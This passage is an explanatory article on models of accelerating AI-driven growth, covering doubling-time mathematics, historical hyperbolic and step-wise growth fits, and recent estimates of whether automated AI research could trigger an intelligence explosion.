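# How AI-driven growth could accelerate: shrinking doubling times, uneven paths, and booms that end in catastrophe

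## Doubling times and growth that speeds up

Some models of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) predict growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The thing that doubles may be the level of AI software, the amount of work AI systems do, or the output of the whole economy. The prediction rests on a feedback loop. AI systems take over part of the research that improves AI, the improved systems do more of that research, and the resulting technology raises output, which pays for more computers and more research. Mathematicians and computer scientists have described versions of this loop since the 1960s, and economists have more recently built it into their standard models of growth. In its simplest mathematical form, the loop makes the growing quantity infinite at a finite date, which hardly anyone takes literally. Current disputes are about whether anything like the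 growth before that date could happen, how long it would last, and where it would lead.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate gives the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. A doubling time gives the number of years the quantity needs to become twice as large. Each follows from the other. At a yearly growth rate g,

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, one that grows at 15% in about 5, and one that grows at 30% in about 2.6. (The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well at 3% and runs somewhat low at 30%.) For comparison, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts world output in 2019 at twice its level in 2000. That is a doubling in 19 years, or about 3.7% a year. Economists who write of "explosive growth" usually have in mind something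 like ten times the present rate. Over a decade, growth of 30% a year multiplies an economy almost fourteenfold, where 3% adds about a third.

Doubling times also distinguish different kinds of growth. Under linear growth, each doubling takes longer than the last. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 10 every year takes 10 years to reach 200, another 20 to reach 400 and another 40 to reach 800. Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant. A quantity that grows by about 7% every year doubles about every 10 years. Exponential growth can also be slow, as in a savings account that earns 1% a year. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising, so that the doublings take, say, 10 years, then 8, then 6.4.

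Growth can be high without accelerating. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek list the possibilities that standard economic models allow. One is a permanent step up to a higher growth rate, as happened in the Industrial Revolution, when world growth rose from near zero to over 2% a year. After such a step, the doubling time is shorter but constant. In their more extreme cases, the growth rate never stops rising.

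Roodman uses a small example to show how growth can accelerate. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and human capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Four times the output allows four times the reinvestment, so in the next generation each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling technology along with the other inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. If technology stays at its starting level, the same rules give output of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. Technology causes the acceleration because any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a factory or a field.

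### The basic growth law

Many of the simple models reduce to a single equation. Write A for the growing quantity (in models of AI research, usually the level of AI software) and t for time:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

The left side is the speed at which A rises. That speed is proportional to A raised to the power 1 + ε, where ε is the feedback exponent, and the constant c sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^ε. Every time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^ε.

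When ε is zero, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. When ε is negative, the growth rate falls as A rises, and at ε = −1 the right-hand side is c, so growth is linear. When ε is positive, the growth rate rises with A and A grows hyperbolically. The value of ε for AI research is an empirical question, and the estimates are rough.

The length of each doubling follows from the law with a little calculus. Adding up the time that A needs for each small gain on the way from A to 2A gives

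time from A to 2A = (1 − 2^(−ε)) / (εcA^ε)

Only A^ε changes from one doubling to the next. It is 2^ε times larger after each, so every doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a time D, the whole infinite sequence takes

D + D·2^(−ε) + D·2^(−2ε) + … = D / (1 − 2^(−ε))

The terms of this series shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite number. A therefore passes every finite level before a specific date, which is the model's finite-time singularity. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones solve the same law in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) and reach the equivalent result that the time left until A becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of ε and the starting growth rate (the continuous rate, cA^ε).

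The easiest case to follow is ε = 1, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 8 years, the next three take 4, 2 and 1, and the infinite series of doublings takes 8 / (1 − ½) = 16 years in total. After 15 years, A is 16 times its starting level. It reaches about a thousand times its starting level less than six days before the end of year 16.

Such a curve gives little early warning. At year 4 the hyperbola has reached 1.33 times its starting level, while an ordinary exponential that doubles every 8 years has reached 1.41. Both have doubled by year 8, and by year 15 the exponential has not quite quadrupled. Anyone with noisy data from the first eight years would struggle to tell which curve they were on.

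The size of ε matters as much as its sign:

| Feedback exponent (ε) | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Years to the singularity, if the first doubling takes 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 119 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 11 |

Mathematically, any positive ε produces a singularity. But at ε = 0.1, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and growth would look practically exponential for decades. The singularity also depends on the exact form of the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that under slightly different equations, growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity in finite time.

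### What "singularity" means

In these models, the singularity is only the date at which the solution of an equation becomes infinite. Elsewhere the word has broader meanings. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the term in 1983 and popularized it with his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which made superhuman intelligence its defining feature. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a loose sense (technological change so rapid that its consequences become unpredictable), a moderate one (machines that design ever more intelligent machines) and a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity). Only the strict sense depends on the mathematics above, so a person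 can expect a singularity in either of the other senses without expecting hyperbolic growth.

Critics object that these models predict infinite output in finite time, which is absurd. Robert Solow, whose own growth models economists still teach, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually and another for it to exceed "any stated bound before Christmas". The summary of Tom Davidson's report on explosive growth from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving lists the same objection, but Davidson still concludes that explosive growth driven by AI is plausible.

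The modellers mostly agree that the infinity won't actually occur. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes A will reach infinity; they typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before the predicted date. He compares it with exponential population growth, which fits the early years very well until overcrowding, at first too slight to notice, comes to dominate. Roodman likewise treats an infinity as a sign that a model loses accuracy outside a certain range because a factor it neglects has begun to matter, possibly the time innovations take to spread or the depletion of natural resources. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics rule out unlimited speed and intelligence, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

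This defence seems right but incomplete. If we stop the 16-year example a full year early, A has still grown sixteenfold, so a good deal of the acceleration remains without the impossible end. But we can't tell from the equation where it fails. If the neglected factor takes hold during the second doubling instead of the twentieth, the hyperbola was never a useful description. The date of the singularity would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on ε and the starting growth rate.

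### Capability, AI labour and output

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the feedback argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. As Chalmers reconstructs the reasoning, a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, its successor will surpass it, and each successor can repeat the step. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now usually refers to AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less.

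Good's argument concerns capability, meaning how well a system can think. Each machine surpasses its designer, but the argument doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. The improvements could continue forever but keep shrinking, so that capability never passes a fixed ceiling, or they could be large but take centuries. As Chalmers notes, the argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, and that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops the machines from using their abilities.

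In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave a timetable for a different quantity, computing speed. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems take over the research. The first doubling then takes two years. Because the AI systems now run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. Together, these and all later doublings take four years, which is the ε = 1 case again with a shorter first doubling. The AI systems become faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it and Good's intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. He also identifies a "population explosion" in Solomonoff's paper, a rapid rise in the number of AI researchers.

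AI labour, the total amount of work that AI systems do, increases with both the speed and the number of systems running. In the simplest models, it is the stock of computing hardware multiplied by the amount of AI work that each unit of hardware yields. It can therefore grow with no gain in capability, when a company runs more copies of the same system on more chips. But a more capable system might need ten times as much hardware for each task, so the same chips would do fewer tasks.

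Recent economic models of AI research tend to measure AI's labour rather than its capability, partly because capability has no agreed unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Saying that intelligence has doubled has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. Measuring A by the work that a fixed amount of hardware yields avoids this problem, but Ord observes that such a model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also spend their effort on making AI more intelligent.

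Even if machine intelligence grows explosively, output, the value of the goods and services an economy produces, may not. Aghion and colleagues consider a machine intelligence that improves itself according to the basic law with a positive ε, and so becomes unbounded in finite time. If production also depends on physical tasks that even a superintelligence cannot radically improve, those tasks limit total output. Aghion and colleagues cite the history of computing as a caution. Machines became roughly a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, doubling in speed about every two years, but economic growth did not accelerate. This shows that one input can improve enormously without speeding up economic growth. The parallel is imperfect, because those computers did not do the research that produced their successors, and the models of AI-driven growth depend on that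 link.

"Takeoff" refers to the period in which AI capability, or output driven by AI, moves from familiar growth rates to far higher ones. The two might do so years apart, or only one might do so at all. Output can also accelerate without AI. In Roodman's figures, which begin in 10,000 BCE, the world economy doubled faster, on average, as it grew larger, and nearly all of that happened before anyone had built a computer.

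## Whether past economic growth followed a smooth curve or a series of steps

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They reasoned that a larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate and pool their efforts against nature, whereas crowding slows the growth of fruit flies competing for food in a milk bottle. In the data, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people, which corresponds to a feedback exponent of about 1 in the basic growth law.

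TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the prediction. But the fit was more robust than the joke about Friday the 13th suggests. He and his colleagues calculated that, from the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

Even so, the forecast has failed. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, note that the date is now a month away and world population remains finite. The formula gives well over a trillion people for early October 2026, but there are a little over 8 billion. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since fallen by half.

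The number of people stayed on course for much longer. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was ahead of the curve even in 1994. Growth in the 1960s had been faster than the curve required, and the surplus took decades to run out. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3% a year, which world population has never reached. Judged by the number of people alone, the forecast would have seemed to be holding up a quarter of a century after the acceleration had ended.

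### People, ideas and food

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the acceleration an economic explanation. He begins with production. Write B for the level of technology and p for population, and take the amount of land as fixed:

output = B·p^α

The exponent α is below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before.

The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When income per person rises above a certain level, population grows, leaving less land for each person, until income falls back to that level. Better technology therefore produces more people at the old standard of living. If α is two thirds, doubling the level of technology lets the same land support eight times as many people. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared pre-industrial societies and found evidence that better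 technology led to larger populations that were not much richer.

Finally, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice the population therefore means twice the ideas, which everybody can use. The growth rate of technology is then g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the pieces together gives

growth rate of population = g·p / (1 − α)

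which is von Foerster's law again. It applies to the world, or to any region cut off from the rest. Kremer points out that Belgium is richer than Zaire because it can use technology from everywhere, and its small population doesn't hold it back.

Kremer tested the law on population figures going back a million years. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. For the 3 billion people of 1960, it gives growth of 1.6% a year, and the actual figure for the following decade was 2.0%. By 1980, growth had broken from the pattern. The line gives 2.3% for that year's 4.45 billion people, but the actual figure was 1.8%. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another and found faster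 technological change in those that began with more people.

Falling birth rates break the loop because more output no longer leads to more people. Kremer's fuller model shows why this was likely to happen eventually. Technology grows faster and faster until population can't keep up, and income per person starts to rise. Higher income at first means more surviving children, but at high incomes it means fewer, partly because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children. Population growth therefore peaks and then declines, without any famine or environmental collapse.

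Economic growth need not stop when that happens. Kremer also considers a more general equation for research, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones:

dB/dt = g·p^ψ·B^φ

Here ψ measures how strongly research responds to the number of people, and φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders the next discovery. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in technology takes more effort than the last. If population rises with output, the equation gives accelerating growth even so, for plausible values. If population grows at a fixed rate n, technology growth settles at a steady rate of ψn/(1 − φ). The same research process can therefore produce a hyperbola or an ordinary exponential, depending on whether more output leads to more researchers.

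### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman asked whether output, which kept growing when population growth slowed, had stayed on a hyperbolic path. He preferred output to population because he thinks it better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. His series of gross world product runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. A smooth hyperbola fits the series very closely. Its feedback exponent is about 0.55, so each doubling takes a little over two thirds as long as the last.

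A smooth curve leaves out shocks such as the Black Death and the fall of Rome, which have lasting effects because a smaller economy also grows more slowly afterwards. Roodman therefore built a version of the model in which random disturbances affect later growth. This version also suited his unevenly spaced data, in which the first two points are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. He hoped that allowing for chance would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

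Chance greatly affected when output exploded in the simulations. In one history that began in 10,000 BCE, output exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. The median date was 1527 CE, and output eventually exploded on nearly every path. For paths that start from actual output in 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the calculated chance of never exploding is 1 in 10^69. That last figure assumes that the equation holds at every size the economy might reach, which is the point in dispute, so it shouldn't be read as a real-world probability.

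Roodman also tested the model on data not used to fit it. He fitted it to the data up to 1700, simulated many paths forward to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the simulations, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. If the model were correct, the actual values should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Three very high results in a row suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a real break with the past.

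Since 1990, by contrast, all four data points have fallen below the model's predictions. Output in 2019 was still close to the smooth hyperbola, but the curve implies growth of more than 6% a year by then, and actual growth had averaged 3.7% since 2000. World population was in much the same position around 1990, with its level on track but its growth rate already far too low. The slowdown could still be a pause, as Roodman says, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

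### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, begins from the idea that the growth rate is steady within an era and jumps between eras. A faster way of growing starts as a tiny part of the economy, keeps growing at its own rate, and eventually becomes large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole economy. This faster way of growing may only become possible once the economy reaches a certain size or density.

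Hanson fitted two versions of a growth model to estimates of world output going back to two million BC. The simpler version treats output as the sum of four exponentials. His preferred version combines three exponentials through a formula that allows each transition to be sharp or gradual.

| Era | Doubling time, sum of four exponentials | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred version |
|---|---|---|
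| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed transition, from 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Farming takes over shortly after 5000 BC in both versions. That change was sharp, which makes sense to Hanson because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The change to industry was gradual because industry and farming improved each other. In his preferred version, it is so gradual that industry's contribution overtakes farming's only in 2020, and the economy's 15-year doubling time in the late twentieth century reflects a mix of the slow farming rate and the fast industrial rate.

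Hanson extrapolates by assuming that the next jump will resemble earlier ones. In the preferred version of the model, the doubling time became about 250 times shorter with farming and about 145 times shorter with industry. Another jump of similar size would shorten it from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes more loosely of "days, not years". The timing is much less certain. If each era multiplies output by a similar factor, the next jump was due in 1976 or 1996. If each era instead lasts for a similar number of its own doublings, the jump is due around 2067 or 2075. In Hanson's illustration of such a jump, the new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

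This relies heavily on only two transitions. (Hanson adds a third, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human economies, but concedes that brain size isn't directly comparable to output.) The models have had some predictive success. When Hanson fitted the sum of exponentials only to data up to 1900, it implied 35-fold growth by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version implied only 22-fold growth, and it has also done poorly since. It puts the midpoint of the transition in 2020, when growth should have been the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year and rising. The world economy has grown much more slowly than that, and more slowly than Roodman's hyperbola implies.

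Hanson reports that both of his versions miss the data by less than 2% on average, while the best hyperbola misses by 10% and becomes infinite in 2004. But we would expect a sum of four exponentials to fit more closely, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. Hanson does not adjust for this difference in his comparison.

### What the old figures can support

The modern era has been much shorter than any before it, with much faster economic growth. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, treats this as undisputed and offers two explanations: growth accelerated continuously, or a new mode of growth began. Choosing between them requires reliable growth rates for the millennia before 1700, and hardly any exist.

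Most of the output figures for that period are derived from population figures. Hanson used a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who took modern incomes from other data but estimated earlier ones from population growth (DeLong 1998). Hanson (2000) explains that population growth and income per person seem to follow a simple relation at the low incomes of roughly 1850 to 1950, and that DeLong applied this relation to earlier times. The population figures come largely from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer also used, so Kremer's and Hanson's results are not independent. McEvedy and Jones assured readers that they had not pulled numbers out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." DeLong warns that agreement among several authorities shows only that their estimates are similar, and they could all be wrong.

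Kremer considered whether bad data could have created his result. Random errors would tend to hide the pattern he found. If scholars underestimate the population in one century, growth into the next looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. It would be more serious if the people who made the estimates shared a theory that shaped them. But Kremer observes that McEvedy and Jones seem to have believed that population grew in steps, rising after a great invention and then levelling off. If that belief influenced their estimates, it would have made a smooth hyperbola harder to find.

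Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, examined the claim that growth was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century, and found the evidence weak. When he fitted the growth law to population data up to 1700, the exponent was between −0.2 and 0.5, so he could not rule out steady exponential growth. He also collected research based on radiocarbon dates which suggests that farming set off separate surges in different regions. The arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes in the Old World, a one-off event, contributed to the rise between 1500 and 1800. Farming economies also differed from industrial ones in so many ways, including their energy sources and institutions, that Garfinkel doubts a single equation with constant parameters could describe both. He considers a series of steps, or no clear pattern, at least as plausible as a noisy hyperbola.

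Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and his own test on 1820 also suggests this. But he objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested for an exponent of exactly 1, when the important question is whether it is above zero. He also wanted a version of the step theory that explains in equations why steps occur, but knew of none.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that year-by-year growth rates are too noisy for this purpose and that long spans are better to compare. Suppose output grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. Kremer's table has population rising from 4 million to 170 million over that period, or about 40-fold. Even very bad data would not be off by that much, so growth must have sped up somewhere between the last ice age and 1700. This seems to me to rule out a single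 constant rate, but a jump at the start of farming would explain the gap as well as a smooth curve would.

Income per person can turn sharply upward while technology accelerates smoothly, so the sudden rise in living standards after 1800 also doesn't settle whether growth came in steps. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, built a single growth model that matches both the thousands of years in which living standards barely rose and their dramatic increase in less than two centuries. Kremer's model behaves similarly. Faster technological progress first increases the population, and raises incomes only later, when births can't keep pace.

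The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, argues that its defenders confuse high growth with accelerating growth when they use this history. China's growth of 10% a year in the 2000s was high but not accelerating, and the same would be true of a steady rate ten times today's. Thorstad holds that the fastest sustained growth ever observed was exponential, and that calling acceleration the norm for most of history is misleading. He adds that he is disputing a claim about machine intelligence, which economists' debates about output do not establish.

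His distinction is sound, and it means China is not evidence for a hyperbola. His opponents reply that a history of moves from slower to faster growth is a history of acceleration, whether or not the rate was constant in between. Hanson's steps support this over a long enough span. In his preferred version, output doubled about nine times in the hunting era before the doubling time halved about eight times, and the figures for farming are similar. Averaged over whole eras, that amounts to a feedback exponent of roughly 0.9. If the pattern continued indefinitely, each era would be over a hundred times shorter than the last, so the combined length of all the eras would be finite. A series of steps can therefore lead to a singularity too, as Roodman pointed out in his reply to Garfinkel. Hanson expects physical limits to end the pattern before then.

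Even someone who distrusts both models has reason to take seriously the possibility that growth will accelerate again. Growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be overconfident to rule out another acceleration. Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving calls this an ignorance perspective. The argument doesn't establish when growth would accelerate or what exponent it would follow.

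### From population to AI labour

AI could restore the feedback loop that falling birth rates broke. Rich societies do not use additional output to raise more children, but they could use it to build more AI systems. If those systems do research, the number of researchers would again rise with output. Growth often accelerates for this reason in economic models where AI replaces human labour. Li and colleagues describe hyperbolic growth as having returned "as a hypothesis about software".

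The population record gives this hypothesis some support. It suggests that a loop between researchers and output can speed up an economy for a very long time, and that the acceleration ends when the number of researchers stops rising with output. It also shows that the acceleration can end long before growth approaches infinity, since world population never grew faster than 2.1% a year. An AI loop would face different limits because computers, unlike people, don't take twenty years to mature. Historical data don't measure those limits.

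It also does not provide the feedback exponent for AI research. In Kremer's loop, doubling technology multiplied the population by as much as eight. In the simplest models of AI research, with a fixed stock of hardware, doubling A only doubles the amount of AI labour. The AI loop therefore needs better returns to research than the human loop did to accelerate.

The long record of population growth can settle little about whether AI progress would accelerate, because it determines only a combination of ψ and φ. To separate them, Kremer adds two modern figures, technology growth of 2% a year and population growth of 1%, and obtains ψ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5. In the simple AI loop, the feedback exponent is ψ + φ − 1, so these values give 0.6, and growth accelerates quickly. With technology growth of 1% instead of 2%, the same equations give ψ = 3/2 and φ = −1/2. The feedback exponent is then zero,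 and AI progress does not accelerate. Both pairs of values fit the million years of population growth equally well. Both also describe technology in general, and software may respond to research effort quite differently from ploughs and steam engines. Finding the exponent for AI requires data on AI research itself, especially on how much extra progress each increase in effort has produced.

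## How automated AI research could shorten doubling times

When AI systems do AI research, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they can then improve the software further. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this loop and its consequences in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use an improved system for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

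Automated AI researchers could be very numerous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computers to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, but even the low end is 2 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. That may be too optimistic, since a system could reach expert level by using far more tokens on each problem.

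Replacing thousands of researchers with millions would raise the rate of progress once. For progress to keep accelerating, the workforce must keep growing faster than research gets harder.

### From research effort to the feedback exponent

Chan and colleagues describe software progress with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

Here A is the level of AI software and E is research effort, the effective number of researchers. This is the research equation that Kremer took from Charles Jones, with λ in place of ψ and 1 − β in place of φ.

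The exponent λ determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is A^(−β)E^λ. With a fixed research staff, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so at β = 1 the growth rate halves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data collected from the web.

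To keep the growth rate constant, a company must hire enough researchers to cancel the effect of β. E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so every doubling of A requires 2^(β/λ) times as many researchers, or 2^(1/r), where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Each doubling therefore takes 41% more researchers if r is 2, and four times as many if r is 0.5.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips, and that A measures how much work each chip yields. Doubling A then doubles the number of researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. When r is above 1, this is more than the company needs to keep the growth rate constant, and growth speeds up. When r is below 1, it is too little, and growth slows down. Putting E = kA into the equation gives

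dA/dt = k^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the basic growth law with c = k^λ and a feedback exponent of

ε = λ − β = β(r − 1)

which is positive exactly when r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but the two numbers are otherwise not comparable.)

The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is most natural when better software makes existing systems cheaper to run. But much software progress makes it cheaper to train a system of a given ability, and companies use the savings to train a more capable one. Chan and colleagues assume that this also raises the effective number of researchers in proportion, though they concede that this is questionable. Tadepalli objects to treating ability and numbers as interchangeable, which would imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's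 original GPT models.

### A tenfold faster pace in about a year and a half

For their projection, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of the central estimates for three subfields of AI in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. These values give r = 1.39 and ε = 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

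The projection also needs a length for the first doubling. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, from recent estimates of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The later doublings follow:

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Level of A, relative to the start | Growth rate, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
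| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 | 11.4 |

The infinite series of doublings adds up to 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or about 19 months. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, so it reaches ten times its starting value when a tenth of the 19 months is left, after about 17 months. By then, A has doubled about 8.5 times, and a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. Chan and colleagues stop there and note that r must eventually fall below 1 because computing has physical limits.

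Small changes in the inputs move these dates considerably. Li and colleagues show that if 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the very start, instead of the time A actually takes to double, the singularity comes after 16.65 months, because growth is already speeding up during the first doubling. Changing the starting pace has a larger effect. Ho and Whitfill assume that software efficiency roughly triples each year, or doubles every 7.6 months. Starting from that pace, the tenfold speed-up takes 29 months.

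The value of r matters most. With β held at 1.01, the pace increases tenfold in under 9 months if r is 1.9, in 31 months if r is 1.2, and in almost ten years if r is 1.05. If r is 0.73, there is no explosion, because each doubling takes 21% longer than the one before.

The value of λ is also strange. If duplicated work is the main effect of adding researchers, λ should not exceed 1, and both Ord and Tadepalli restrict it to that range. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. If we keep r at 1.39 but lower λ to 1, β must be 0.72. The feedback exponent then falls to 0.28, and each doubling takes 82% as long as the last. The tenfold pace arrives after 23 months instead of 17, so someone could accept the estimate of r and still reject the earlier date.

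### Estimating r from the record

The usual way to estimate r starts from a period of steady progress. If the growth rate A^(−β)E^λ stays constant, then λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A, so

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

Researchers can therefore estimate r from how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown, without knowing λ or β separately. But they cannot estimate λ and β individually from steady progress, which is one reason to trust the 1.40 less than the 1.39.

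Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, and compared the counts with existing estimates of how quickly each field's software had improved. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals are wide. The interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so even its low end is just above the threshold. For the other two fields, one interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71, so both are consistent with either fading progress or rapid acceleration.

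The number of papers published is a poor measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, relies on "residual connections", an idea heavily inspired by work in computer vision. A count of language papers would miss that work, but a broader count would include many papers that contributed nothing to language models. The data on software quality are also poor because they give an average rate of improvement instead of yearly figures, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume a constant rate of progress.

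Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on compute (computing power) about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled. They weight compute at two thirds and labour at one third, which gives an r of about 0.96. This method leaves out university research, which OpenAI also uses and which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r, and that alone could move the estimate across the threshold.

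Tadepalli splits the feedback into efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do. An explosion requires sufficient progress in both. Tasks that only humans can do still limit research if efficiency alone improves, and capability gains alone spread the same compute over more tasks. Each part has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether growth accelerates.

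Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). When he repeatedly drew the uncertain inputs at random, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, while 85% of draws in the fastest fifth produced one. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about it.

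### Why past returns may not last

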